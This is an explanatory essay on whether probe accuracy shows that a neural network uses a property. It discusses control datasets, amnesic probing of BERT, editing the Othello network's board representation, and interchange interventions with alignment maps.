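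A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what is commonly believed. This alternative is the hardest to rule out because truth and common belief match on almost every simple statement. TruthfulQA is one attempt to separate them, since its wrong answers include popular misconceptions. *How well do truth probes generalise?* used this dataset to argue that 94.6% of the probes that transferred well measured more than how likely a statement was. But its author doubted that TruthfulQA could separate truth from common belief, and one commenter disputed some of the dataset's labels.

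## Does the model use what a probe can decode?

Even if a probe detects the intended property, the model's later layers may not use it. Since about 2020, researchers have tested this by training models on tasks where the property is useless, and by changing representations inside a running model.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, took 392,702 training pairs for this task and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They call the result a control dataset. Because the tense never varies, it can't help a model choose between the three answers. They built two more control datasets the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

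They trained models on each control dataset and on an equally large sample of the original pairs. Then they froze the models and trained MLP probes with 200 hidden units on ordinary sentences, in which the property did vary. No word that reveals the property, such as the main verb for tense, appeared in both the probes' training and test sentences, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising these words. A probe that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

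| Model | Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training data | Probe accuracy, control dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | Tense | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Sum of word vectors | Subject number | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| Sum of word vectors | Object number | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| LSTM, averaged | Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| LSTM, averaged | Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| LSTM, averaged | Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

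They also tested two other versions of the LSTM. The largest gap across all 12 comparisons was 2.6 points, and in two of them the probe did slightly better on the model trained on the control dataset.

Much of this information came from the GloVe word vectors the models started with, which already contain a lot of grammatical information. When the averaged LSTM started with random word vectors instead and trained on all the original pairs, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, probe accuracy for tense was about the same with the control dataset (63.1%) as with ordinary data (63.8%).

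High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's task requires a property. The experiment doesn't show that the models trained on ordinary data ignored tense, because a model could encode tense even when the task doesn't need it and still use it when it helps. The control datasets also probably still contained some present-tense sentences, since Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences using parser-based rules that agreed with the existing tense labels 89% of the time.

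They had more control in an artificial task, where the model read two strings of letters and judged whether both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted *c* at random into half of the strings. Although *c* had nothing to do with the task, a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. This was true of every probe they tried, with 10 to 1,000 hidden units per layer, so using a smaller MLP probe didn't solve the problem. Using a smaller model helped more, since *c* was harder to decode from models with fewer hidden units, which did the task just as well.

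This is unsurprising if networks map every input to a different vector, as the equal-information theorem assumes. Such a network preserves all the information in its input, whether or not it uses that information.

### Removing a property

If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, removing part of speech from its vectors should make its predictions worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this by using linear probes to find what to remove.

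1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses. If a two-class probe's weight vector $w$ has length 1, replace each vector $h$ with $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$. For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3, 1, 5)$, then $w \cdot h = 2.6$ and $h' = (1.44, -1.08, 5)$. The weighted sum $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every vector, so this probe no longer works.
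3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors. Other directions may also predict the property, so remove the ones that this probe finds.
4. Repeat until a new probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the altered vectors to the layer of BERT that predicts words, and measure the change in its predictions.

A probe with more classes has more weight vectors, so each round removes more directions. For 12 part-of-speech tags, Elazar and colleagues removed 264 directions in 22 rounds. Removing that many could do damage regardless of what the directions encoded, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

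The table shows results for BERT's last layer, whose vectors have 768 entries. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, but in this test the words were visible. With nothing removed, it predicted 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
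| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the model. The rank correlation was less than 0.1 in absolute value (p = 0.87).

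That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but mostly because 86% of words have the same label. If we subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction rises to 0.77. If we also subtract the loss caused by random removal from the loss in word prediction, the correlation is 0.52. With only six properties, a rank correlation needs to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so we can't conclude much about the overall relationship from this experiment. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which a property's codelength did correlate with whether the model's predictions were consistent with that property.

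The results for phrases are better evidence that a model can ignore what a probe decodes. The probes were about 25 points more accurate than guessing the most common label, yet removing from the last layer information about where phrases start or end slightly improved word prediction. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered word prediction accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word from its context.

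The layer where a property was easiest to decode also wasn't always the layer where removing it mattered most. With visible words, a probe could decode the 12 part-of-speech tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing them did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell 41 points. With hidden words, removal mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes were accurate only towards the last layers.

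### Removing too little or too much

The method removes only what linear probes can decode. Suppose a vector contains two binary entries and the property is their exclusive or. The first linear probe would do no better than chance, so the experimenter would stop without removing anything. The next layer could still compute the exclusive or and use it, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the property was absent or unused.

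Elazar and colleagues removed linearly decodable part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, leaving the input words unmasked, and then trained new probes on the layers after it. The new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the removal. The later layers had made part of speech linearly decodable again, probably by computing it from the remaining information about word identity.

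Removing a property can also destroy others, because a linear probe may rely on anything that correlates with its labels. Kumar, Tan and Sharma found that removing negation damaged a classifier that had no reason to use it. To remove dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional vector. Removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so the result is weak evidence that the model uses dependency labels.

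To check whether the removal had destroyed other information, they gave each word's correct label back to the model as 32 extra numbers and retrained its word-prediction layer. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered completely. For dependency labels it recovered only to 74%, so the removal must have destroyed something else. The full recovery is less conclusive, because the retrained layer might have learned to make up for other losses.

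The mistakes BERT made after part-of-speech information was removed are more convincing evidence that it uses this information. With hidden words, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 47% to 35% on verbs. Random removal had little effect on conjunctions and determiners. In place of "and", "of" and "a", BERT predicted words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. We would expect these mistakes if BERT no longer had the information it used to predict the right part of speech.

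### Editing the Othello board

If the model uses a property, an experimenter who edits that property instead of removing it can predict exactly how the output should change. The network trained on lists of Othello moves is a good test case because changing the colour of one disc changes which moves are legal.

Li and colleagues used their MLP probe to make such edits. They chose one square and adjusted the network's vector until the probe reported a different colour there, by repeating the step

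$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the vector, $\alpha$ the step size, $p(x)$ the probe's prediction, $B'$ the edited board and $\mathcal{L}$ the cross-entropy between the two. Training a probe changes its weights to fit the vectors, whereas this procedure changes the vector and leaves the probe alone. They edited five successive layers, since later layers might otherwise restore the original board from information that the first edit hadn't changed.

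If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, the test compared them with the network's nine most probable moves. Each illegal move on the network's list and each legal move missing from it counted as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for 1,000 positions that can arise in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for 1,000 positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network could not have learned what to play in the second set by memorising games.

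Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit with a single vector addition at each layer. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the linear probe's direction for "mine" to the network's vector. They also emptied squares where a player had already moved, which Li and colleagues had not tried.

| Edit | Errors without an edit | Errors using the MLP probe | Errors using the linear probe |
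|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

When the experimenters changed the vectors so that the probes decoded a different board, the network made the right moves for that board. The network therefore uses the board that the probes decode. This evidence is strong because neither kind of probe had any information about the network's moves.

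The board only partly explains how the network chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it also uses simpler methods late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Their edits still worked at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network was still using the board.

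The linear and MLP edits changed colours about equally well, although the MLP probe's labels had made the network's representation of the board look non-linear. So a successful edit shows that the network uses the information, but not that the probe correctly describes how the network stores it.

### Interchange interventions and alignment maps

Other causal tests compare a whole network with a hypothesised algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues use the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". One possible algorithm stores in a variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

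An interchange intervention tests whether the network has such a variable. The experimenter runs the network on the sentence about the mango and on another sentence in which the first person named is the giver, then copies the part of the second run's vector that supposedly stores the variable into the first run. With the same replacement, the algorithm would answer "Kristi", so the network should too if it has the variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

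The experimenter also has to decide which part of the vector stores the variable. An alignment map $\phi$ is an invertible function that rewrites the vector as a new list of numbers, $\phi(h) = (u, v)$, where $u$ stands for the variable and $v$ for everything else. The swap then produces

$$h' = \phi^{-1}(u_{\text{source}},\, v_{\text{base}})$$

where the base is the run being changed and the source is the run that supplies the new value. If $\phi$ is a rotation, $u$ measures the vector along certain directions, so the test assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Researchers usually find the map by distributed alignment search, which trains $\phi$ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

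### Matching a network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that for any algorithm that solves the same task as a network, some unrestricted alignment map makes the network pass every interchange test. They assume that the network solves the task, the set of inputs is countable, and every input has its own vector at every layer. They also assume that every layer has vectors that would lead to any desired output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

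The idea is easiest to see with a single variable:

1. Every input has its own vector, so a map can identify the input from the vector. It can then run the algorithm on that input, write the value of the variable into $u$ and keep a record of the input in $v$.
2. A swap that changes the variable combines a value from one input with the record of another. The network never produces this combination by itself, so we can define $\phi^{-1}$ for it however we like, provided the map stays invertible.
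3. We choose a vector that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer.
4. If the swap leaves the variable unchanged, the network gives its ordinary answer, which is right because it solves the task.

The map can identify every input and supply the right answer for every swap, so the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting. Pimentel, who co-wrote this paper, had used the same assumption of distinct inputs in earlier work with other colleagues, where it made all contextual representations equally informative.

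A network with random weights doesn't solve the task, so the proof doesn't cover it, and we need experiments to find out whether a flexible map can succeed there. Sutter and colleagues got their perfect scores on language models with random weights using the task with two names and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which had failed to learn the task.

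The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, so its score didn't reflect that change. Simpler non-linear maps reached 100% only later in training. A linear map came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

Map complexity also affected which layers seemed to contain a variable. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs and judge whether both pairs matched or both differed, non-linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate at every layer, but linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones. From the linear results alone, an experimenter might conclude that the network stores the results of the two comparisons early and then discards them. The most complex map still scored over 80% when the network had random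 weights.

Some attempts failed. For an algorithm that stores the first input itself, all the maps stayed near 50%, probably because they were too small. On the task with two names, the map also did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. It had learned something specific to the training names, just as a probe can memorise the tags of individual words. Testing on new names reveals this, so such flaws in the learned maps are easier to detect than the theorem might suggest.

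### Do linear maps solve the problem?

Causal tests still require assumptions about how networks store information, because the experimenter must choose a type of alignment map instead of a type of probe. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is a reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise balancing the map's accuracy against its complexity. They find it intuitive to treat the linear map's agreement with the model's progress as evidence of linear storage, but say they can't justify this formally. Their linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

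*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need more than one dimension. This is a reasonable argument for trying linear maps first. But most searches have assumed linearity, so they would probably have missed a non-linear variable.

A linear map can also make an unused property look used. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but if it became negative, later layers would produce a plural verb. Now swap along the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, putting the value from a plural sentence, $(-1, 0)$, into the run on a singular sentence, $(1, 0)$:

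$$h' = (1, 0) + \big[(-2, 0)\cdot u\big]\,u = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The second entry is now negative, so the verb becomes plural. The intervention succeeds even though the network never uses the first entry. Distributed alignment search might well choose this direction, because its training rewards the right outputs.

A linear probe for number would put all its weight on the first entry, because the second never varies. Editing along the probe's direction would leave the verb unchanged, correctly showing that the network doesn't use the first entry. The Othello edits have this advantage over a map trained on the network's outputs.

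The linear maps in *Parasite Features* made false connections of this kind. One map made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper reports that rotations failed to recover the variables in tasks that needed more expressive maps, but that more expressive maps were more likely to make false connections. It still encourages researchers to try more expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided that they check each apparent causal pathway.

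Earlier work had raised a similar concern that changing a subspace can alter the output through a parallel pathway. Defenders of the method replied that such cases may come from particular ways of evaluating the interventions. In the two-entry example, swapping each entry separately would reveal the problem. But in a real model, the experimenter doesn't know in advance how to divide a direction into its parts.

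*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm respond identically to matching interventions, this doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, the experimenter must also require each one to have its own block of the network's state. The result then depends on how the experimenter is allowed to divide the state into blocks.

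### What else does a representation need?

Philosophers often require three things of a representation: it carries information about something, the system uses it for that information, and it can misrepresent. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they don't meet the second requirement because the tree doesn't use them to keep track of how old it is. A car's fuel gauge meets all three. It carries information about the fuel level, the driver uses it to decide when to stop for petrol, and it can be wrong, so a driver who trusts a gauge stuck at half full will run out.

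By this standard, a probe's accuracy is evidence only that the information is present. BERT's last layer contains information about phrase boundaries that the model doesn't appear to use, at least when the words are visible. The Othello network does use its representation of the board, and editing that representation makes it, in a sense, wrong. The edited vector describes a board that differs from the real one, and the network plays moves that would be legal on the board the vector describes.

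A better test of misrepresentation would use the network's own mistakes. When the network plays an illegal move, a linear probe might show a board on which that move would have been legal. Li and colleagues trained a version of the network on championship games, and its most probable move was illegal 5.2% of the time, which would provide enough mistakes for the test.

The possibility of error is another reason to be cautious about powerful probes. Training a probe on the true labels rewards it for giving the right answer even when the network represents the wrong one. Suppose a network treats "love" as a noun in a sentence where it is a verb. A strong probe might work out the right tag from traces of the neighbouring words and hide the network's mistake. A probe that reproduced the mistake would be less accurate but would better describe what the network represents. Using a linear probe reduces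 this risk but doesn't remove it, because the traces may be linearly decodable.

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they relate brain activity to a computational model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that they usually fit a linear regression from neural recordings to the model's features (citing Ritchie et al., 2019). Some object that allowing any linear mapping is too permissive, and others that requiring linearity may be needlessly restrictive.

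The philosophical requirements rule out treating decodability alone as representation, whether or not the probe is linear, but they don't settle how complex a probe should be. To show that a system uses a state, or that the state is wrong, we first have to identify the state, which requires a probe or an alignment map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that the choice of which maps to allow is closely connected to the role we want representations to play in explaining a system's computation. Both probes work well for predicting how an edit will change the Othello network's moves, but "mine" and "yours" is the better description for explaining how the network's layers compute those moves, because it also explains why some attention heads attend only to one player's moves.
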